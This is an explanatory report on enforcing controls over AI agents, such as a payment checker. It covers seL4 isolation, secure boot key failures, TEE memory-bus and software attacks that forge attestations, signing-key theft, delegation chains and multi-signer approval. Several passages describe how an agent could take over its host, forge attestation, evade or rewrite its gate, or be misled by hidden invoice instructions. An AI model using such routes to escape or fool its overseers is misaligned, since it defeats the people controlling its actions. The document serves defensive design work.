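The seL4 kernel is the best-known attempt to remove kernel flaws altogether. It has about 10,000 lines of code, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA wrote a specification of what each kernel operation should do. In 2009 they finished proving, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that the C code does exactly that for every input and in every state the kernel can reach. Under the proof's assumptions, no program can crash the kernel or make it write past the end of a block of memory.

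Later proofs show that one program can't read or change another's memory unless the system's configuration permits it. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code. On those processors, the guarantee doesn't depend on the compiler, so Thompson's attack would fail.

The original proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. It also uncovered more than 140 faults that earlier testing had missed. The program was small and written by experts, which suggests that many faults may remain in an ordinary kernel.

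The proof assumes that the processor and memory work as their manuals describe, but a Rowhammer attack breaks that assumption. It also assumes that a few hundred lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct, and that devices that can write to memory directly, such as network cards, don't overwrite the kernel. The main proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

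A company could use seL4 to put the checker in one compartment and the AI agent, with an ordinary copy of Linux, in another. Even if the agent took over its copy of Linux, it could not get into the checker's compartment. This would much better support Governable AI's claim that software attacks on the controller will fail. But engineers would still have to configure the compartments correctly. If they gave the agent's compartment direct access to the payment connection, the kernel would allow the agent to use it.

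### Start-up keys marked "DO NOT TRUST"

The seL4 proof does not apply to a machine that starts a different kernel. Secure boot is supposed to prevent this with its lists of allowed and forbidden programs. The Platform Key, which is the root of trust for secure boot, controls who may change those lists.

*PKFail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, disclosed that hundreds of products used a test key as their Platform Key. The key came from American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers. AMI had probably included it as an example, and the device makers were supposed to replace it with their own keys. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives the total as 813 products and reports that some of the test keys contained the words "DO NOT SHIP" or "DO NOT TRUST".

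Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images and found untrusted keys in more than 10 percent of them, according to Candid.Technology. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

The private half of one of these keys had leaked, so an attacker needed no expensive equipment. According to Binarly (2024), an attacker could defeat secure boot on an affected device from within its operating system, without opening the case. The attacker could add a malicious program to the allow list, and that program would then start before the kernel and any checker. The cryptography worked correctly, but anyone with the leaked key could produce signatures that the device would accept.

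CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, advises owners to install new firmware from the manufacturer. Microsoft and its partners have also released a tool that replaces the test keys. Until an owner applies one of these fixes, measured boot may help. The TPM's register 7 covers the secure boot keys, so a verifier that can recognise the test keys could reject a machine that uses one.

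The TPM also runs software, which can have flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a fault in sample code from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. An ordinary program could exploit the fault by sending malicious commands to the TPM, and might then read data stored there. AMD believes the TPMs built into its firmware have the fault.

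### Three attacks on the memory bus

A TEE encrypts its data before sending it from the processor to the memory chips. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this encryption, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a memory module and its slot.

All three exploit deterministic encryption. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext under the same key. Somebody who watches the connection can't decrypt the data but can see when a value repeats. If a location in the checker's memory holds only "approved" or "refused", the observer sees two ciphertexts there and learns what both mean as soon as one decision becomes known. A program that makes a digital signature can reveal its private key in a similar way, through the pattern of values it reads from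 memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Reported cost of equipment | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Watches encrypted data | Attestation key from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Redirects memory addresses | Access to protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Under $1,000 | Watches encrypted data | Key behind Intel's SGX and TDX attestation, and a program's signing keys on AMD SEV-SNP |

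SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others.

#### How the attackers forged attestations

The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers behind WireTap used a key stolen in the attack to forge SGX reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They told The Hacker News (2025) that any hacker could now "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

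Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the attack to current servers in *TEE.fail* (2026). Earlier work had put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000, but they built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attack also requires control of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), which the machine's owner already has but a physical intruder would have to gain.

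SGX and TDX attestation both depend on the same Intel program, which holds a secret key called the Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the keys that sign individual reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then create their own signing keys and produce valid reports about any software, running anywhere.

Every check in the attestation exchange between the purchasing company and its bank would still succeed. The signature would trace back to Intel, and the nonce and measurement would be correct, but the company could be running a modified checker on a machine with no protection.

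#### What happened to GPU attestation

According to Intel's documentation, a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE) on its own, and the main processor's TEE supplies the measurements needed to establish trust in the GPU. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a chatbot interface and a tool for writing code, both without TEE protection. The attack did not require a key from an NVIDIA chip, and the researchers did not report extracting one.

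A provider who owns its servers could run a cheaper model and show customers an attestation from another machine. This weakens the case for using trusted execution environments (TEEs) to prove which model generated a text.

On AMD's machines, the keys came from a program inside the protected area (the TEE), not from AMD's attestation system. That is still serious for a payment checker that signs its approvals inside the TEE, because anyone who steals its key can approve payments without the checker.

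#### Changing memory after the start-up check

Battering RAM can alter memory as well as read it. In 2024, the same group showed that a memory module could misreport its size and so give an attacker access to protected data. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven, the university that led both projects. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes a start-up check for a misreported size. The researchers told The Hacker News that it becomes malicious later "with just a flip of a switch".

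They could then corrupt protected memory or replay it by putting back an old encrypted copy. The company could use a replay to restore the checker's pre-payment record of a purchase order. The order would look open again, and the checker would approve the same invoice twice.

### When is it reasonable to exclude physical attacks?

Intel and AMD both replied that their TEEs are not designed to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

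The exclusion partly reflects an engineering choice. An older version of SGX for personal computers changed the encryption on every write, which defeats this kind of attack. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte, so Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support that much. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair existing processors with an update, so they will probably remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

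The makers don't always exclude physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces firmware updates against a different attack that also needs physical access. The makers seem more willing to defend against a physical attack when a firmware update is enough to stop it.

Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on whom the company or its customers want protection from. An AI agent can send commands and exploit software but can't open a server and insert a circuit. If the company wants to contain its own agent, a locked server room makes the exclusion fairly safe. Governable AI relies on the same exclusion in its assumption H2. But the new attacks make it much cheaper for a technician to attack the hardware on an agent's behalf.

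The bank's situation is different because it wants protection from the company, and nobody can stop the company from opening its own server. An attestation whose threat model excludes physical attacks therefore gives the bank little protection against a determined owner with $1,000, although it still exposes an owner who cheats only in software or makes a mistake.

Renting the machine from a cloud provider makes it harder for a developer who might cheat to tamper with the hardware. In the proof-of-guardrail experiment, the developer ran the agent on Amazon's hardware and had no access to the memory modules. Users then had to trust Amazon's guards and staff as well as its chips.

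The bank needs a way to confirm where the machine is, since a forged report could claim any location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) and *TEE Anchor* both explore ways to provide this assurance, and *TEE Anchor* relies on an organisation to endorse machines. The bank could also accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting these measures. They seem sensible, but they add a second party to the chain of trust, because the chip maker vouches only for the processor and someone else has to vouch for the building it is in.

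### Breaking a TEE with software alone

Some recent attacks need no physical access, so the makers' exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover them. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind AMD's attestation keys from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. Each chip has a secret called the root seed. Put simply, a version of the firmware numbered v, from 0 to 255, gets this value:

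secret for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The secret for version 10 is the root seed hashed 245 times, and the secret for version 11 is the seed hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but computing version 11's secret from version 10's would require reversing the hash, which nobody knows how to do. An attacker who breaks into version 10 therefore can't sign a report that claims to come from version 11. But anyone who obtains the root seed can compute the secret for every version.

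To get the seed, Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the processor's built-in security chip, with old firmware installed. They then found that AMD had protected the stored seed against reading but not properly against writing, which let them work out its value. An attacker needs full control of the host machine and the ability to replace its firmware, which a server's remote management system can provide.

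AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first stage as a legacy attack that is impossible on firmware with the 2021 fix. This is a weak answer for an outsider, because the attacker here chooses which firmware to install and can go back to a version without the fix. The version number in the attestation report was supposed to expose that choice, but someone who holds the root seed can forge it. A bank could still protect itself by refusing all reports from Milan processors.

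Other attacks exploit the way SEV-SNP starts up. *RMPocalypse* targets the table that records which virtual machine owns each piece of memory. Overwriting 8 bytes of this table compromised all of it and let the researchers forge attestation values. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used only software to misdirect messages between parts of the processor, so that its security chip set up the protection incorrectly. They too could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

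These results matter more for containing an AI than the memory-bus attacks do. An agent that gained full control of the host would be in much the same position as the attacker in these studies, and wouldn't need a technician to tamper with the hardware.

### Will AI find flaws faster than people can repair them?

The researchers who broke these systems spent much of their time working out how undocumented software behaves. AI models are getting better at this work. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic benefits from such claims, but an operating system's developers can check whether a reported flaw is real.

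Defenders can use the same models, and they can search their code before releasing it, while an attacker often has only the compiled program. A small program may also have few enough flaws that its developers can find nearly all of them. AI could also make proofs like seL4's easier to produce, which would rule out whole classes of flaws. If every component were easy to update, better tools for finding flaws might well favour the defenders.

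Repair times vary widely, however. Lean's developers fixed some of its bugs within hours. AMD learned of Shen and Qin's opening attack on 6 January 2026 and asked them to keep it secret until 12 May, even though a fix for its main server processors had existed since 2021. For PKfail, each manufacturer had to issue new firmware and each owner had to install it. The code that starts AMD's security chip and the deterministic encryption are permanent parts of the processor, so only new hardware will remove a flaw in them, however quickly AI can find it.

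Old flaws may also become more dangerous. AMD's 2021 bulletin gave no technical details, so Shen and Qin had to reconstruct the flaw from the firmware before they could exploit it. Models good at analysing compiled programs could shorten that work and make many briefly described flaws usable against unpatched machines.

Attestation can help get security fixes installed. Researchers found a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. AMD released a fix, and customers can confirm from the attestation report that it is installed. The bank could refuse payment orders from any machine without the fix, which would give the company a strong reason to update. On a Milan processor, though, someone with the root seed could forge that confirmation too.

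## Who holds the signing keys, and what happens if one is stolen or misused?

Shen and Qin could forge AMD's attestation reports because they had obtained a secret that only AMD's chips were supposed to hold. Every signature in a chain of trust depends on such a secret, so the purchasing company has to decide who may use each of its keys and consider what a thief could do with a stolen one.

### Separate keys for separate jobs

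The company needs keys for at least three jobs:

| Job | Who uses the key | How often | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing rules and checker code | A few senior people, on an offline terminal | A few times a year | Replace the checker or raise every limit |
| Approving actions | The finance manager or the checker | Many times a day | Make forbidden payments look approved |
| Identifying agents | Each agent's software | With every request | Make requests in one agent's name |

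The key that signs rules and code is the most powerful, but it can stay in a safe for most of the year. The checker's approval key has to be available whenever an invoice arrives. An agent's identity key is closest to the AI model, and hidden instructions in an invoice may have misled that model. The company should therefore make sure that losing this key does the least damage. A thief who has it can request a payment, but the checker still applies the 2,000-euro limit.

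Separating identity keys from approval keys works only if the recipient of a signature checks what the key is for. If a company's bank accepts any valid signature from the company, an agent's identity key also works as an approval key.

### From a person to an agent to another agent

A delegation chain is the signed record by which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a courier and uses a shipping agent that another firm runs. The chain might look like this:

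1. The finance manager signs a statement that the agent with public key A may pay registered suppliers up to 2,000 euros per invoice until Friday.
2. The purchasing agent uses private key A to sign a statement that the agent with public key B may spend up to 150 euros on a courier for one order, until midnight.
3. The shipping agent uses private key B to sign a request to pay a registered courier 120 euros.

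The gate checks every signature and confirms that the key named in each statement signed the next one. It also checks that no agent passes on more authority than it has. For example, it would reject the chain if the purchasing agent had given the shipping agent a limit of 5,000 euros, which is higher than its own.

Narrowing permissions at each step doesn't limit total spending. A manipulated purchasing agent could authorize ten other agents to spend 2,000 euros each, and all ten chains would pass verification. To prevent this, the finance manager has to set a total limit, and a single gate has to track spending across all the agents.

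### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces its donation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. The alliance is also forming a group on how people can delegate actions to agents, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

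AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds of signed mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, which means that it authorises one exact purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example with a pair of limited-edition sneakers:

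1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair from a named shop, at no more than $200.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, shows the limits to the user. If she agrees, it signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the shop signs the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this order. Hashes tie them to the open mandates and to the shop's exact order.
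5. The provider of the user's payment card checks the amount and the payee before it releases a payment token. The shop checks the goods.

The protocol's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from misleading an agent, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A thief can't use a stolen open mandate without the agent's key, or apply a stolen closed mandate to a different order. A misled agent might still choose a poor pair of sneakers, but it can't spend more than $200.

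The weakest part is the protection against spending the same $200 twice. AP2 forbids an agent to sign a second purchase under an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. Card providers and networks may reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. The rule therefore relies partly on the agent, which the designers consider a possible attacker. One passage assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", its language model. This looks like a mistake, because another passage suggests that ordinary code should check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. A card provider that kept its own list of used mandates would give much better protection.

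AP2 also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign mandates with its own key instead of the user's. This saves users from managing credentials, but anyone who stole the supplier's key could forge mandates for all its customers.

### What if someone steals one agent's key?

AP2's current version does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies how organisations can record such delegation so that investigators can later establish who delegated what. In the paper's scheme, each organisation signs a hash of every output its agent releases, together with a reference to the record of the agent that delegated the task.

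Organisations can record a delegation in at least three formats. In a linked list, the receiving organisation adds a hash of the delegating organisation's record to its own record, which it then signs. In the second format, the hash covers the whole chain so far, and again only the receiving organisation signs. In the third, both organisations sign the same description of the step.

The difference matters when someone steals a key. A thief with the shipping firm's key could copy the hash of any record from the purchasing company that he had seen, and claim that the company had given him a job. The first two formats accept this claim because they never ask for the company's signature. The study covers four cases:

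| Stolen key | What the thief tries | Only the receiver signs | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping firm's | Invent a job from the purchasing company | Accepted | Rejected |
| The purchasing company's | Change its record after the shipping firm has referred to it | Rejected | Rejected |
| One organisation's | Rewrite the steps among its own agents at the end of a chain | Accepted | Accepted |
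| Both | Invent a step between the two organisations | Accepted | Accepted |

The paper's short proof shows that these results follow almost directly from who has to sign. The experiments mainly check the software, which rejected all 27,000 malformed records in tests where the keys were safe. In a working system with a language model, the software also rejected a false claim made with only the receiver's key, while the linked list accepted it.

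The second signature adds little time. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average with both signatures, 826 with the linked list and 771 with no record. Since two signatures take more work than one, the linked list's slower result is probably due to variation in the model's response time. The larger drawback is that the delegation fails if the delegating organisation isn't online to sign it.

The description that both organisations sign includes a hash of the receiving agent's output, so the delegating organisation signs after the work is done. Its signature is useful for an investigation but comes too late to authorise a payment. Liu and Yu also don't check whether authority narrows at each step. A company would need signed limits before the action, as in AP2, and this kind of record afterwards.

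### Theft: Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the victims included the US commerce secretary, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Several sources linked the group to China.

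The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, which are statements that let people into their email accounts. Because of two mistakes, the group could use this key to forge a token for any account it wanted to read.

First, the key was still in use after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. No system warned staff that a key was getting old.

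Second, the key was meant only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's mail system also accepted it for company and government accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company had begun publishing the public keys for both types of account in one place. Its software library checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was for the right type of account. The mail system's developers assumed the library checked both.

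The State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes and had written its own alert for unusual activity. Microsoft revoked the key on 24 June.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. In March 2024 it added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board considers an unexplained theft much worse than an explained one, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that the thieves used. The thieves may also have taken other keys.

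The second mistake is probably easier for the purchasing company to repeat, because its gate, its bank and its suppliers may all use a library that returns "valid" without checking whether an agent's identity key is authorized to approve a payment.

### A compromised issuer: DigiNotar

An attacker can impersonate a company without stealing its key if a certificate authority will certify a false one. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates for well-known websites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google's servers in connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

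DigiNotar kept its private keys in hardware modules designed to prevent copying. The intruder could use the keys without copying them, because he controlled the computers that sent requests to the modules.

DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but didn't tell the public. The public learned of the Google certificate in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of acceptable keys for Google's sites. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure of revoking every false certificate. Browser makers stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates, including the genuine ones on Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt in September.

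Browsers at that time let almost any certificate authority vouch for almost any website, so a break-in at a small Dutch company could endanger Google's users in Iran. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) proposes a system for identifying AI agents that removes this weakness. Each organisation runs its own authority, and others accept its certificates only for that organisation's agents. An intruder who took over the shipping firm's authority could create false shipping agents but not a false purchasing agent.

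They tested the design in a simulation where agents from one organisation sent requests to another:

| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| An authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| The agent's certificate has expired | 54% | 100% |
| The whole partner organisation is compromised, and others have revoked it | 37% | 93% |

The figures without the check are fairly high because the AI models sometimes refused suspicious requests on their own. A high success rate is unsurprising because the checks are simple comparisons. Everything ran in a single program, and Nguyen and Husain left out replacing old keys, the task Microsoft failed at.

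### A genuine key that signs the wrong thing: Bybit and Nikon

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from several people, each with a private key in a separate hardware device.

Investigators hired by Bybit found that the attackers hadn't stolen any of these keys. Instead, the attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet's software, and altered the web page where Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the hardware devices received a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own. The devices' small screens showed technical data that the signers couldn't easily interpret, so they approved the transaction with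 genuine signatures.

Safe's web page had the same role as the trusted surface in AP2. The AP2 specification requires that surface to use ordinary, predictable code with no language model. This requirement protects the surface from persuasive text, but it doesn't prevent attackers from changing the code, as they did with Safe's page, which was also ordinary code.

A device can also sign the wrong thing without any person being deceived. In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photos as evidence of where they came from. A photographer soon found that he could load a picture from another source onto the camera and combine it with a new exposure, and the camera would sign the result as its own photo. Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked all the certificates it had issued. Nobody had extracted a key from a camera, but a valid signature no longer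 showed that the whole image had been taken by the camera that signed it.

A payment checker would make the same mistake if it signed "approved" without looking up the order.

### Weak key hardware: ROCA and EUCLEAK

Keys in secure hardware are safe only if the hardware generates and uses them properly. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's security chips generated keys for RSA, a common signature method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the key is secure only if nobody can find those primes. To save time, Infineon's software chose them from a small, recognisable subset of primes.

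A flaw in some RSA keys let an attacker work out the private key from the public key, which anyone may have. Researchers estimated that finding the primes of a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards because of the flaw, which also affected some TPMs.

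Keys that people generated elsewhere and loaded onto the chips were safe. Engineers normally advise generating keys on the chip itself, and in Governable AI each signer's USB device generates its own private key. This is still good advice, because copies of a key generated elsewhere may remain outside the chip, but following it makes everyone with the same chip depend on one manufacturer's code.

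In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's software. The time a chip took for one step of a signature depended on a secret number. Roche could work out the private key in a YubiKey, a popular USB security key, by opening the device and measuring its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. The equipment cost roughly $11,000. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. Owners can't update the software on a YubiKey, so those with older models have to replace them.

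An attacker in another country could have used ROCA against thousands of keys at once, while EUCLEAK requires getting hold of each device. A signer who keeps her key in a safe and notices when it's missing is reasonably well protected against EUCLEAK.

### Does hardware storage prevent misuse?

Storing a key in hardware makes it much harder to copy. If Microsoft's crash-dump theory is right, a hardware module would have prevented the leak, because the key would never have been in the crashed program's memory. Hardware storage also limits how long an intruder can do harm. An intruder who can only send requests to the module can't sign anything after the owner shuts him out, while a thief with a copy of the key can still sign anywhere, at any time.

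A key that nobody can export can still be misused, as happened at DigiNotar, Bybit and Nikon. A signing module, like the USB keys in Governable AI, usually receives only a hash, so it can't distinguish a routine transfer from one that loses $1.5 billion. Keeping the approval key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) with the checker would help, because the key could then be used only after the checker had examined the full payment order.

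### Credentials that expire quickly

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. Storm-0558 used a seven-year-old key, but a stolen agent key in AP2's sneaker example would work with that mandate for at most an hour. That is still enough time to make a payment, so the mandate also needs a low spending limit.

The issuer of the new credentials needs a key that lasts longer. Short lifetimes therefore shift the risk from many agents to one issuer, which the company can guard more closely. They work well for agents' identities and single approvals, but less well for the signature on a car's checker, because the car may go for weeks without a connection and an expired certificate could stop the brakes from responding.

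### Revocation

The owner or issuer of a key revokes it by telling everyone who relies on it to stop accepting it, which works only if the message reaches them. A verifier can download a list of revoked certificates or ask the issuer about each one, but an attacker who controls the network may be able to block both. Many browsers have accepted a certificate when they got no answer, because rejecting it would have made websites unreachable whenever the issuer had an outage.

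A payment gate, by contrast, should hold the payment until it has checked for revocations. A car needs a compromise. It could keep driving with its old rules but refuse to install new ones until it has checked.

Liu and Yu's software rejected a revoked key in their tests, but each verifier keeps its own list, and the software doesn't provide a way to pass a revocation on to other organisations.

Revoking a stolen key can also invalidate signatures made before the theft. If a thief took the checker's key on Tuesday, the approvals from Monday are genuine, but he can backdate a forged one to Monday. Unless someone independent recorded when each signature appeared, the company may have to reject every signature made with that key. When Nikon revoked its certificates, customers lost the ones for their genuine photos too.

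### Public logs

Google's engineers responded to DigiNotar and similar incidents with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without evidence that they were logged. Google can then search the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered. If this system had existed in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate within days of its creation.

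Nobody should be able to remove an entry from the log unnoticed. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers every entry. If an operator alters an old entry, the final hash changes. To prove that an entry is in a log of a million, the operator only needs to supply 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so independent observers need to compare the final hashes they receive.

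The purchasing company could set its gate to load a new checker or rules file only if the file's hash is in a public log. A thief with the signing key would then have to log the harmful version's hash before using it. This gives the company a chance to respond only if someone watches the log and the gate waits a day or so before loading anything new.

Publicly logging every approved payment would reveal the company's business, but an internal log could serve a similar purpose. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had looked for tokens that its own systems would not have produced.

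A log wouldn't have prevented Bybit's loss, because the transaction took effect as soon as the signatures were complete. Google describes Verifiable Intent, a standard it developed with Mastercard, as a "tamper-proof log" of agents' authorised actions. Even if nobody can alter such a log, it would still record an authorisation that someone gave while looking at a false display.

### How much does approval by several people help?

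Governable AI's designers suggest requiring signatures from M of N authorised people. Suppose three people can sign new payment rules, any two signatures are enough, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of compromising each signer. If these chances are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least two signatures is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent

The first part covers the three possible pairs of signers, and the second covers all three together. Requiring two of three signers to approve is therefore more than 30 times safer than relying on one.

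Now add a 0.5 percent chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a false display:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0053, or about 0.53 percent

The risk is now about 18 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Requiring all three signatures would reduce the risk only to 0.50 percent, and the company could no longer change its rules if one signer lost her key. Halving the chance of a false display would reduce it to about 0.28 percent. These percentages are invented, but the Bybit case shows that the shared cause deserves most of the attention.

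The signers should therefore use different computers, with software from different suppliers, to work out what they are about to sign. They could also compare the file's hash by phone. A checker can also help. If Bybit's wallet had enforced a rule allowing only ordinary transfers to a short list of addresses, it would have rejected the transaction whatever the signers saw on their screens. Someone must be able to change such a rule, but changing it needs even more careful approval than a transfer.

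Getting approval from several people takes time, so it works best for rules and checker code, which are rarely signed. For everyday payments, a low limit and a checker are more practical.

### Quantum computers and long-lived root keys

A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. The method works against RSA and, in modified form, against elliptic-curve signatures. The examples in AP2 use elliptic curves, as do the prototypes by Liu and Yu and by Nguyen and Husain.

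No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to break a 2,048-bit RSA key. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do so in less than a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million qubits. Because the machines are improving while the estimated requirements fall, any forecast of when such a key could be broken is very uncertain.

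A mandate that expires in an hour is easy to protect, because its issuer can switch to a new signature method when necessary. Root keys are much harder to change, because a manufacturer may fix the public key permanently in a chip so that no attacker can replace it. If a car sold in 2027 stays on the road for 15 years, its key must resist attackers until 2042. Anyone who calculated the matching private key could sign a harmful checker for every car of that model, and the owners could not install a new root.

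Old records would also become less reliable as evidence, because an attacker could forge an approval dated 2027 with a valid signature. A hash of the genuine records in a public log from that year would expose the forgery, because known quantum attacks weaken hash functions such as SHA-256 much less than they weaken these signatures.

NIST published standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers in 2024. One of them, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, which makes it a cautious choice for a root key. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for the method Liu and Yu used. Adding that much data to every message between agents would be a burden, but it hardly matters for a file that a car loads a few times a year. A manufacturer that doesn't fully trust the newer methods can store two root keys in the chip, one for a newer method and one for an older one,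 and require both signatures on every update, so that an attacker would have to break both methods.

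## What can these designs contribute to the oversight of deployed models?

A checker can stop only what passes through its gate. A payment leaves the purchasing company through one connection to the bank, so the company knows where to put the gate. But bad advice from a chatbot takes effect when a reader follows it, perhaps days later and away from any computer the developer controls.

### Which effects can a gate cover?

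The table sorts a deployed model's effects roughly by how well a gate can cover them, starting with the easiest.

| Effect | Where the gate would sit | What a rule can check exactly | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Between the agent and the bank | Amount, supplier, open order | Whether the invoice is honest |
| Database change | In front of the database, with the only account that can write to it | Which records change, and how many | Whether the new entries are true |
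| Machine command | On the controller, in front of the motors | Speed, angle, temperature | Whether the sensors are right |
| Code release | Between the stored code and the machines that will run it | Passed tests, reviewers' signatures | Everything the code might do |
| Email | At the mail server | Recipient, attachments | Whether the message is honest |
| Advice | Between the model and the reader's screen | Forbidden words | Whether the advice is sound |
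| Persuasion | In the same place, message by message | Very little | What many conversations do to people's beliefs |

Databases are in one respect easier to protect than bank accounts, because many let a program try out a change before making it final. If an agent that should correct one supplier's address tries to overwrite 40,000 records, the gate can count them and cancel the change.

Code releases are harder. The gate can require tests and signatures, but once the new program is running, it acts with its own permissions. The company can limit the damage by releasing the program to a few machines first. It should also keep the gate's code out of the agent's reach, or the agent could release a new version of the gate.

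Coverage also depends on how the agent reaches the system. Zhu and Cai explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) that a call naming an operation and its arguments is easier to check than the same operation performed through a screen. The gate receives an amount and a supplier if the purchasing agent calls a payment function, but it may receive only the position of a click if the agent uses the bank's website with a mouse and keyboard.

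Zhu and Cai also distinguish levels of authority, from recommending an action, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. An agent that only recommends is often the safest, because a person can catch its mistakes, but its effects are harder to gate. If it advises an employee to pay a fraudulent invoice and she enters the payment, a gate on the agent can check only the text of its advice. A gate on the payment system would check her payment too, so companies should put gates next to the effects they worry about and apply them to people as well as to AI.

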